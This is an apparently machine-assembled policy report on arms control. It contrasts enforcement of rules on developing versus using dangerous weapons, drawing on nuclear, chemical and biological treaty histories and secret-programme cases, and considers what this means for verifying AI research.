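# Development and Use of Dangerous Technologies: Why They Pose Different Governance Problems, and What This Means for Verifying AI Research

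## The argument and the stages it separates

Arms control agreements limit which weapons states build and how they use them. A common argument in the field holds that these two kinds of limit need different enforcement. Others can see and trace the use of a weapon, so a rule against use can rely on how they respond afterwards. A rule against making a weapon needs someone to watch in advance, because the ability to make one spreads quietly. The same question now comes up for artificial intelligence, as governments and researchers ask how much of the work on AI systems an outsider could ever check.

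In biology, for example, the virologists Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier submitted papers in 2011, one to *Nature* and one to *Science*, showing that the H5N1 influenza virus could spread between mammals. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals print only the general conclusions and leave out the methods, because the results could be used for harm as well as good. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and let Kawaoka's paper go forward in full and Fouchier's in a revised form. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that tracks arms treaties, lists both decisions in its history of the Biological Weapons Convention. By the time the board gave its first opinion, two laboratories already had the results it was worried about. The board had manuscripts to read only because the scientists wanted to publish, so it would not have seen work that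 a laboratory chose to keep secret.

Suppose someone releases such a virus in a city. People fall ill, doctors send samples for testing, and governments start asking where the outbreak came from. They know that something has happened and roughly when, though they may not find the source quickly, or at all. When a laboratory first gets an experiment to work, people outside it see no comparable sign.

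### From research to use

Several stages lie between that afternoon and an attack. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists such stages in its definition of arms control, which covers agreements to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. Fielding and employment are military terms for deployment and use.

*Research* produces knowledge or methods before anyone builds a particular weapon or system; the H5N1 experiments are an example. *Development* means designing, building and testing a particular weapon or AI system. For AI, it includes training, the computation in which a model learns from data. *Production* means making the thing in quantity. *Possession* means having it, however it was acquired, and treaties usually cover it with verbs such as "stockpile" and "retain". *Use* means employing a weapon or an AI system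 in an act that affects others. *Proliferation* is the spread to more actors of the ability to make or run the technology, and is not itself one of these stages.

*Deployment* means different things to soldiers and software engineers. To deploy a weapon is to place it with the forces that would fire it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarises work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who describes widely deployed weapons as those "integrated into States' military operations". A missile can stay deployed for decades without anyone launching it, and inspectors can count it during that time. A deployed AI system, by contrast, is already in use, either for outside customers or inside the company that built it. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it can begin before any release or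 without one.

### The premises

The argument about development and use has no single author. Its parts lie scattered through the literature on arms control, and even the writing that carries nuclear lessons over to AI keeps them apart. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of that kind; some of them deal with how hard software is to observe, others with preventing harm before it occurs. Reconstructed from such pieces, the argument runs like this:

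1. The ability to make a dangerous technology grows in small steps, and each step looks like ordinary scientific or industrial work.
2. Use is a discrete event, which others notice and can trace to whoever did it.
3. To enforce a rule, the other parties must detect a breach and must also establish who committed it.
4. A rule on use can therefore rest on response. The parties wait for a breach and then retaliate or punish.
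5. A rule on development cannot wait in this way, because no event sets off the response. It needs monitoring in advance.
6. For AI there is a further premise. If the gravest harm can come from building a system, or soon afterwards, a rule on use comes too late.

In this report, *monitoring* means collecting information about an activity, with or without the consent of the people observed. *Verification* means using that information to judge whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. *Attribution* means establishing who carried out an act, with enough confidence to respond to it.

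How closely dangerous work resembles ordinary work depends a good deal on the technology. The resemblance is closest in biology. Seltzer, in *The Seventh Review Conference of the Biological and Toxins*, reports a long-running dispute over whether anyone can tell peaceful biological research from weapons research at all, and NTI notes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require particular materials, and Seltzer points out that nuclear treaties work mainly by tracking such materials and technologies. The steps toward a nuclear weapon may also be small, but they depend on materials that inspectors can monitor. Software is closer to biology in this respect. CNAS observes that a "smart" bomb or car can look exactly like a "dumb" one because the algorithm inside isn't visible.

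The argument depends on both detection and attribution at the stage of use, and these can also fail. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons that fungi produce, to its allies for attacks on resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. The UN Secretary-General sent two groups of experts to the region, and neither reached a conclusion. The accusation was not enough to establish that an attack had taken place, let alone who had supplied the poison. NTI concludes that investigators must arrive while the evidence is fresh and have full access to the sites and the victims.

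The historical record on the step from traceable use to enforcement mostly concerns reciprocity, the fear that the other side will do the same. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared, before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol banning the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James D. Morrow's study of violations of the law of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that unilateral restraint was rare.

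That supports the idea that rules on use can rely on a response to violations, but it adds a condition the argument tends to leave out: somebody must be able and willing to respond. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War but, CNAS notes, never against powers that could retaliate in kind. Bashar al-Assad used it on his own people in Syria without fear of retribution. Neither government's use of gas depended on whether outsiders could identify it as the culprit.

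Responding to a violation can also destroy the rule that the response is supposed to protect. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. The British could easily detect the bombs and tell whose they were, but they could not tell that the crews had made an error. Rules that depend on retaliation are vulnerable to such accidents, and Lamberth and Scharre count it against a rule if a state could break it by accident.

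### Which stages the treaties cover

If the argument is right, we should expect treaties on development to have inspectors and treaties on use to work without them. Lamberth and Scharre's classification of agreements makes this easy to check. In their account, non-proliferation treaties try to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon. Bans, such as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon but do not restrict the underlying technology. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the numbers, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear forces. Other agreements restrict or forbid only the use of a weapon in war.

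Their account of non-proliferation needs correcting against the treaty they use as the example. Under Article II of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (text in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Article IV then protects the right of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and scientific information. So the treaty lets the underlying technology spread, on condition that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can keep account of the nuclear material. The treaty forbids these states from acquiring a bomb, but inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium, long before any bomb exists.

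Five treaties give a fair spread of stages:

| Treaty | Stages covered | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use in war | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Production and possession, for states without nuclear weapons; no ban on use | Yes, by the IAEA, in those states only |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and possession; use by a later understanding | None; parties can complain to the UN Security Council |
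| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, possession and use | Yes, including inspections at another party's request |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Use | None |

The two treaties that cover only use fit the expectation. The operative sentences in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) concern the use of gas and bacteriological methods in war, and the treaty has no article on possession and no inspectorate. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, attributes the omission to the Protocol's place in the laws of war, which left states free to acquire and stockpile the weapons. According to *Primary Documents*, the American delegation came to Geneva wanting to prohibit the export of gases for use in war, but France suggested a protocol on non-use instead. The diplomats therefore chose to regulate a later stage, use, rather than an earlier one, export. The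 Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) traces the discovery of the dual-use dilemma, that one material or technique serves both civilian and military ends, to the same negotiations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention fits as well. It covers development, and its parties have accepted what OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as "any time, anywhere" inspections with no right of refusal. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the body that carries the convention out.)

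The Biological Weapons Convention does not fit the argument that rules on development need monitoring in advance. It restricts development but has no formal verification, and some states broke it. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* presents it as a supplement to the Geneva Protocol, which had prohibited only use. Article I obliges the parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article mentions neither research nor use, but the parties declared in 1996 that use would also violate the convention.

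Part of the reason is that the convention judges whether a flask of bacteria is legal by its purpose. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) credits this test with keeping the convention up to date, since it covers agents and methods that nobody had thought of in 1972, but blames it for the lack of verification, since states struggle to prove intent. The protocol on blinding lasers also depends on purpose. It prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power, and Lamberth and Scharre think this wording spared the drafters from having to predict how lasers would develop. But a purpose test is much harder for an inspector to apply at an early stage, when the evidence is the contents of a freezer, than after someone has fired a laser weapon and injured people.

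The biological case shows only that a rule can need monitoring and not get it. CNAS also lists several treaties that restricted the building of weapons without requiring on-site inspection, which are more awkward for the argument. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had no verification provision, perhaps because states assumed that they could see a rival's capital ships under construction. The two SALT agreements on strategic arms and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union to check on each other by their own means, such as satellite photographs. All of these agreements limited making or placing weapons, but they could do without inspectors because battleships under construction and missile silos are hard to hide.

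Lamberth and Scharre state the condition more precisely than the usual argument does. They associate formal verification with weapons "that can be developed in secret", such as nuclear and chemical weapons. On that reading, the need for formal verification depends on whether outsiders can see an activity, and the activity's stage is only a rough guide to that. The usual argument works as well as it does because development is often hidden and use is often visible. But there are exceptions to both. Building a battleship is development in plain view, and CNAS expects that an adversary would probably be unable to observe the use of an AI system in the command of nuclear forces.

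### When a rule on use comes too late

Enforcement by response assumes that the parties can absorb the first breach and still respond to it. That is a reasonable assumption for a gas attack on a battlefield, but under the premise about AI it fails in the worst cases. If a system can do grave damage while its developer is still building or testing it, or within days of its completion, a response may achieve little by the time there is an act to trace.

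The idea of restricting a dangerous technology before it is used predates AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens by citing the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind, yet its articles cover transfer, manufacture and acquisition, and none of them bans use. Where a single use would be intolerable, negotiators have restricted an earlier stage and accepted the inspections this required.

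The move is harder to repeat for AI partly because trained models can be copied. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Hatz reports the view, from work on the control of AI hardware, that releasing trained weights is a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel, and one that could undermine controls on chips. Many actors can have the finished system very soon after it exists, so the time between one actor possessing it and another using it may be short. The move is also harder to repeat because software changes quickly. A state could pass an inspection and update its systems after the inspectors left, which CNAS remarks would be far easier than building more missiles or enrichment plants.

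The premise also holds only if building a system can itself be the catastrophe. People disagree about this, and someone who doubts it has less reason to give up on rules about use. Several of the works in Hatz's review call for developers and regulators to prevent harm in advance, with oversight through development, testing and deployment. Others stress that there is no agreement about the risks of AI comparable to the one about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

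Someone who accepts the argument has to look to earlier stages, but none of the five treaties in the table forbids research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects it for peaceful purposes, the Biological Weapons Convention allows it even on dangerous agents, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibitions begin at development. Between 1868 and 1936, the European powers signed six sets of rules on industrial-age weapons, covering bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre find none that tried to stop the spread of the underlying science. A ban on some kinds of AI research would have no precedent in any of these agreements.

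## How weapons programmes have been hidden and found

Several governments have run secret weapons programmes that later came to light, and we can use these cases to test the first premise, that the ability to make a weapon grows quietly. An intelligence service may suspect a programme, or even know about it, years before anyone can prove it in public, so the length of the secret depends on whether we count to suspicion, knowledge or public proof.

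### The Soviet biological programme

At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons work, a few months before it signed the treaty that would outlaw such weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft of that treaty would have banned research too and provided for on-site verification, but the text negotiated by the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight standby plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

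Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which outsiders knew as a pharmaceutical complex. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes a system of "legends", cover stories that gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. If outsiders learned that an institute was working with a dangerous virus, the legend was that it was developing a vaccine. Local officials who asked about a nearby institute were told that its work was defensive and therefore secret. This story was hard to challenge because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work, and most of the scientists and technicians did not know the real purpose.

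In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. The University of Maryland (2013) counts four major research institutes in Biopreparat, and Pasechnik was the director of one of them. He defected nearly 18 years after the decision to expand the programme and 14 and a half years after the convention came into force.

The public learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme later than the British and US governments, which protested privately in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen later occasions on which their leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) presents internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992,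 about 20 years after its expansion began.

An earlier clue came in 1979, when an accident at Sverdlovsk, where the military had a biological institute, caused an outbreak that killed at least 64 people. Moscow did not admit the true nature of the accident until the 1990s, so outsiders had grounds for suspicion but no proof. Pasechnik's defection also left some questions unanswered. Three Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he saw no way of knowing whether offensive work continued there.

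### Iraq, with inspectors in the country

Iraq hid its nuclear programme at a site that international inspectors were visiting. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. In 1982 it began to explore a method that separates the isotopes with large magnets. The weapons programme, which had the cover name Petrochemical-3, eventually employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Davis and Kay both served on the inspection teams that went in after the Gulf War.

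IAEA inspectors kept checking two research reactors at Tuwaitha during these years. Their job was to account for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and the magnets were elsewhere on the site. American intelligence analysts had discounted magnetic separation because it had proved slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. No export controls covered the equipment. The Iraqis ordered the huge iron cores from Europe in a crude shape to avoid suspicion, then finished them at home.

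Analysts did see the main plant, at Tarmiya, which was hard to miss because one building measured about 80 by 120 metres and had more than a hundred large transformers beside it. During the war they thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. They understood its importance only after an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets into the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment.

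The programme was exposed because Iraq lost the war and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. In May 1991 an Iraqi engineer fled and described the magnetic separation project. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound, climbed a water tower and watched about a hundred trucks drive out of the back. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, Iraq sent the United Nations an account of what it called its "peaceful nuclear programme" on 7 July. On 23 September inspectors in Baghdad found design calculations for a bomb, which proved that it was a weapons programme. Counting from 1982, it had stayed secret for about nine years. Here too, people suspected a programme before there was proof. The IAEA recalls that the press had speculated for some years about clandestine work, but without hard information.

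Iraq's biological programme stayed secret for longer after the war. Its scientists had started at the Muthanna chemical weapons complex, and by the end of 1986, according to the United Nations (2005), they were scaling up to produce botulinum toxin. A later plant, Al Hakam, supposedly made protein for animal feed. From 1991 a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, had the right to inspect any site, but Iraq admitted only to limited research. In 1994 an internal report on one inspection concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons. The chronology CBW Events notes that this infuriated some of the team's inspectors.

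The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* explains that the volumes Iraq had imported and consumed pointed to production on an industrial scale, and that the design of the equipment at Al Hakam did not suit animal feed, which was Iraq's cover story. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings in February 1995. On 1 July, Iraq acknowledged an offensive programme but denied that it had put any of the agents into weapons.

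Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. The dates in UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) show that Iraq had already confessed to having a biological programme, so his defection did not expose it, but it did prompt a much larger confession. On 17 August, before the head of UNSCOM had met Kamel in Jordan, Iraq admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. On 20 August it led inspectors to a farm where, the IAEA reports, there were more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and materials. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden them without its knowledge. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) acknowledges that Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors during their first four years.

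| Programme | Start | First firm evidence in outsiders' hands | Public proof or admission | Years from start to public proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological expansion | End of 1971 | Defector, October 1989 | 1992 | About 20 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment and bomb design | 1982 | Defector, May 1991 | July to September 1991 | About 9 |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1986 or earlier | Inspectors' findings, by February 1995 | July 1995 | About 9, four of them under inspection |

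These cases support the premise that development is quiet, but it was not always small-scale. Two of the programmes employed thousands of people or filled dozens of sites. They stayed hidden because each used a lawful activity as cover and because outsiders were looking for something else. Routine inspection exposed none of the programmes. In two cases a defector gave the first firm evidence, and in both Iraqi cases the inspectors had powers that a sovereign state would normally refuse to grant.

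### Development that others can see

Some parts of development are much harder to hide than others. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and a long-range missile has to fly before its builders can rely on it. Making the material for a bomb is less conspicuous, but enriching uranium and extracting plutonium give off detectable emissions or need large plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that monitoring has long concentrated on these steps for that reason. Assembling the weapon is easier to hide because it can be done in a small laboratory.

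Large plants are not always conspicuous, though. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz came to light in 2002, years after the exposure of Iraq's programme had put everyone on guard. Syria had got as far as building a reactor at Al Kibar before Israel destroyed it in 2007. At Tarmiya, in Iraq, analysts could see the building but misjudged its purpose.

How easily nuclear tests could be detected shaped a treaty. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and inspectors could also use their visits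 to spy.

Seismology could not have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits give them a 6 per cent chance of reaching the test, and seven give them 14 per cent. Whether either chance is enough depends on how much a cheat fears being caught and how much the other side would lose by missing one test. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They never reached a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

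Detection has since improved. The CTBTO, the preparatory commission for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, combines seismic readings with measurements of radioactive traces and of sound in the air and oceans. It uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. According to Allison and Herzog, it aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 per cent of the time. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, about a fifteenth of what the Hiroshima bomb released. The target offers less assurance about smaller explosions.

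A test also comes late, because the weapon already exists by then. In a 1949 report, American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon within months, and the test was impossible to overlook. Carl Robichaud, who tells this story in Asterisk, also describes Israel's bomb of 1967, whose makers built it in secret and kept its existence ambiguous.

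### Capability that nobody has to hide

A state can lawfully hold most of what it needs to build a bomb, which is known as latent capability. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear work, including enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, so members can come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking a rule. Allison and Herzog call it "hedging" when a state builds up this capability under a civilian programme and puts off the decision about a bomb. They contrast it with "hiding", which Iraq did, and "sprinting", an open race to a weapon.

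Estimates of how many states have latent nuclear capability vary with the definition. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced treaty members that know the complete fuel cycle, from uranium to bomb material. Robichaud counts two dozen countries with some degree of latency.

Latent capability complicates the argument about development and use. It supports the claim that each step toward a weapon can look like ordinary industry, since here each step is ordinary industry. But the spread of such plants is visible, because inspectors know where the declared ones are and visit them. Inspectors have much more trouble working out what a government intends to do next, and the last stage, assembling the weapon, can be done in a small laboratory. The amount of warning inspection can give depends on the breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and possession of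 the forbidden capability. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq, with its main plant unfinished, had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. A hedging state with a finished plant could be closer.

The ability to build a bomb also does not reliably lead a state to build one. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight candidates for the following decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including China, India and Israel from McNamara's list. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them, and the other four never built any.

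Kennedy's number was much too high as a forecast of weapons, but it looks better as a forecast of capability, since two dozen states with some latency is close to the top of his range. Robichaud concludes that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances protected them without one, export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack made getting one harder and riskier, and over time a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons took hold. The pessimists of the time had assumed the obstacles were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to.

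### Programmes that nobody found

These histories, including the table above, cover only programmes that somebody discovered. They leave out any that are still secret or that a government ended before anyone noticed, which distorts the lessons we can draw from them. Any programmes much better hidden than these would be missing, so 20 years is not an upper limit on how long a programme can stay secret.

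The same problem affects estimates of how often states start secret weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog count four clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these began before 1991, leaving two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. That figure covers only discovered attempts, so to estimate the rate of all attempts, it has to be divided by the chance that an attempt is discovered. The result is 0.065 a year if that chance is 90 per cent and 0.12 if it is 50 per cent. A more careful count of the discovered programmes would not show which chance is right.

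People can also believe in a weapons programme that does not exist. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in November 1969, but Leitenberg reports that for more than a year afterwards, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the work was continuing in secret. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed programme, but this did not prove that it didn't exist, because a well-hidden programme would also have escaped detection. Obstructing inspections is not reliable evidence of a hidden programme either. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because it feared for the regime's survival, not because it had weapons to hide.

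### A model of hiding and detecting

Allison and Herzog ask whether hiding a nuclear programme will get easier over the ten years from 2025. They score technologies for hiding and for detection on an abstract scale. Those that help a state hide a programme, such as 3D printing, simulation software and AI models that stand in for scarce experts, start at 20. Those that help others detect it, such as satellites and sensors, start at 50. Commercial demand raises the hiding score along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in two steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve their detectors in bursts after a crisis.

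The gap between the scores, hiding minus detection, sets the chance that others catch a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

At the starting gap of −30, detection is almost certain. The chance of detection is 55 per cent when the scores are equal, and it falls toward a minimum of 10 per cent when the hiders are far ahead. Allison and Herzog give each of the ten capable states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting an attempt in any year, which works out to 0.05 attempts a year.

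The hiding technologies double every three years, every 25 months or every seven months, depending on the run. In some runs, governments make three large upgrades to detection, the first after a year, and their detectors also become more discriminating. In others, states are opportunistic and may make attempts up to four times as often as normal once the hiders have a big lead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected breakout in ten years.

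| Early doubling time of hiding technologies | Usual detection | Large upgrades | Usual detection, opportunistic states | Large upgrades, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

When states are not opportunistic, these results depend almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection. Before that date, hardly any attempts escape detection. Afterwards about 90 per cent do, so each remaining year adds roughly 0.045 expected escapes (0.05 attempts times 0.9). With a three-year doubling time, hiding overtakes detection after 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years add about 0.17 expected escapes, which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one. With a seven-month doubling time, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the large upgrades barely help because they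 delay this by only about four months. For that case, Allison and Herzog recommend limiting the hiding technologies themselves, for example by controlling model weights, and trying to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

They present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and the starting scores are their own judgement. The case histories give some reason to doubt the gap of −30, which implies that a programme started today has practically no chance of escaping detection. Iraq's programme went undetected for nine years, although the IAEA has since gained wider powers in the states that accept them. The model also bases detection on the balance of technology when a programme begins, so it ignores how long detection takes. It treats an enrichment effort that inspectors uncover in its second year the same as one they uncover in its ninth, when the state may already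 have a bomb.

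## How visible and attributable weapon use is

The Soviet Union and Iraq hid the making of weapons for nine to twenty years. The second premise of the argument is that weapon use, by contrast, is visible and attributable. This premise combines three claims: people notice the act, can identify who did it, and can tell that it broke a rule.

People can see a weapon used and know who used it without being able to show that a rule was broken. In 1915 the rules of war outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres that year, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. The opposing soldiers could see the gas and knew whose lines it came from, but Germany could still claim to have followed the text of the rules. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than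 rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. One likely reason is that under a complete ban, seeing the weapon used is enough to establish a violation.

### A nuclear explosion

A nuclear explosion in a city would be obvious to everyone. If the bomb came by missile, early-warning satellites would probably have recorded the launch, and governments would know within minutes where it came from. A bomb that arrived by truck or ship would leave no flight path. If nobody claimed responsibility, investigators would have to rely on nuclear forensics, which includes analyzing the debris.

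Fallout contains some of the bomb's unburnt uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in it, the forms of an element that differ in weight, gives clues to how its makers enriched the uranium or what kind of reactor produced the plutonium. Some isotopes also work as clocks. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and chemists strip out the americium when they purify plutonium. Whatever americium the sample contains has therefore built up since then:

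years since purification = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241)

If there is a tenth as much americium-241 as plutonium-241, someone purified the material about two years earlier. (The formula ignores the much slower decay of americium itself, and an explosion disturbs the mixture, so analysts would have to correct for that.)

To trace the debris to a country, investigators need samples or production records to compare it with, and a government with a secret programme will not have supplied any. Even a perfect match would show only where the material came from, and the attackers might have stolen it. Nobody has had to do this after a real attack, so we don't know how long it would take or how confident the investigators could be.

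### Chlorine in Syria

The record for chemical attacks is much better. According to OPCW (2022), public reports on 2 October 2016 described a chlorine attack the day before near a field hospital in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. The inspectorate confirmed on 31 January 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder there as a weapon, but did not say who. On 21 January 2026, more than nine years after the attack, its attribution team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, which injured 35 named people and affected dozens more (OPCW, 2026).

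The team has published five such reports on Syria.

| Place | Attack | Attribution report | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8.5 |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9.3 |
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3.0 |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3.2 |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4.8 |

The investigations account for only part of these delays. The team spent 21 months on Kafr Zeita and, according to OPCW (2023), about two years on Douma, where the chlorine killed 43 named people. For some of the remaining time, nobody had the job of assigning blame. An earlier inquiry had established by March 2019 that a chemical attack took place in Douma, but according to Sight Magazine's *Syria denies OPCW's findings on chemical weapon attack in 2018*, it had no mandate to say who was responsible.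 The OPCW's members voted for an attribution team in June 2018, and it began work a year later.

The investigation was slow partly because the team had to consider whether someone had staged the scene. Its chemists examined corrosion inside the Kafr Zeita cylinder, traces of chlorine exposure in the paint and the loss of zinc from the brass valve. The team also went through more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. It could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and it did not have full access to Syria until after Assad fled the country in December 2024.

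Even then it could only establish facts, because it has no authority to rule that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. The member states make that decision, and some of them reject its work. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", as UN News' *Syria* reports.

Some governments acted on their own intelligence long before the inspectors had finished. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, it joined Britain and France in striking Syrian sites a week after the attack on Douma. The years in the table are how long it took to produce a public, international finding, and a state with good intelligence and the will to act can move much faster. Enforcement was still poor, because the attacks on Saraqib and Douma both came after the 2017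 strike.

Syria also allows an unusually direct comparison between using a weapon and possessing it. According to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a team sent by the OPCW in May 2026 found chemical munitions that the Assad government had never declared. They included rockets of the type that struck Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. The team also found aerial bombs of the type used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to the United Nations' *UN / Syria Chemical Weapons*. News of the Ghouta attack spread the same day, but the undeclared rockets were found only after almost 13 years and a change of government.

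### Anthrax by post, and a software update

Biological attacks take longer to notice. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations in New York in letters postmarked 18 September. The first hard evidence of an attack came on 3 October, when doctors in Florida diagnosed a photo editor, Robert Stevens, with inhalational anthrax. Investigators recovered the first of the letters nine days later. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

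The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes the search for whoever sent the anthrax letters. Over seven years, a task force spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. At first it did not know whether a state, a terrorist organisation or one person was responsible. The letters suggested a foreign attacker, with the date of the 11 September attacks at the top and "Allah is great" at the bottom, but the strain suggested that the anthrax might have come from the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, among other places. The task force investigated Steven Hatfill, who had worked there, but genetic evidence later cleared him.

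In 2007 investigators traced the spores to a single flask in the care of another of the laboratory's scientists, Bruce Ivins. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. On 19 February 2010, more than eight years after the first letters, the Justice Department released its summary of the case, concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested the evidence, and in 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

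A government that wanted to retaliate for the anthrax letters in the autumn of 2001 could not have reliably identified the attacker. Based on the letters, its best guess might well have been a foreign one.

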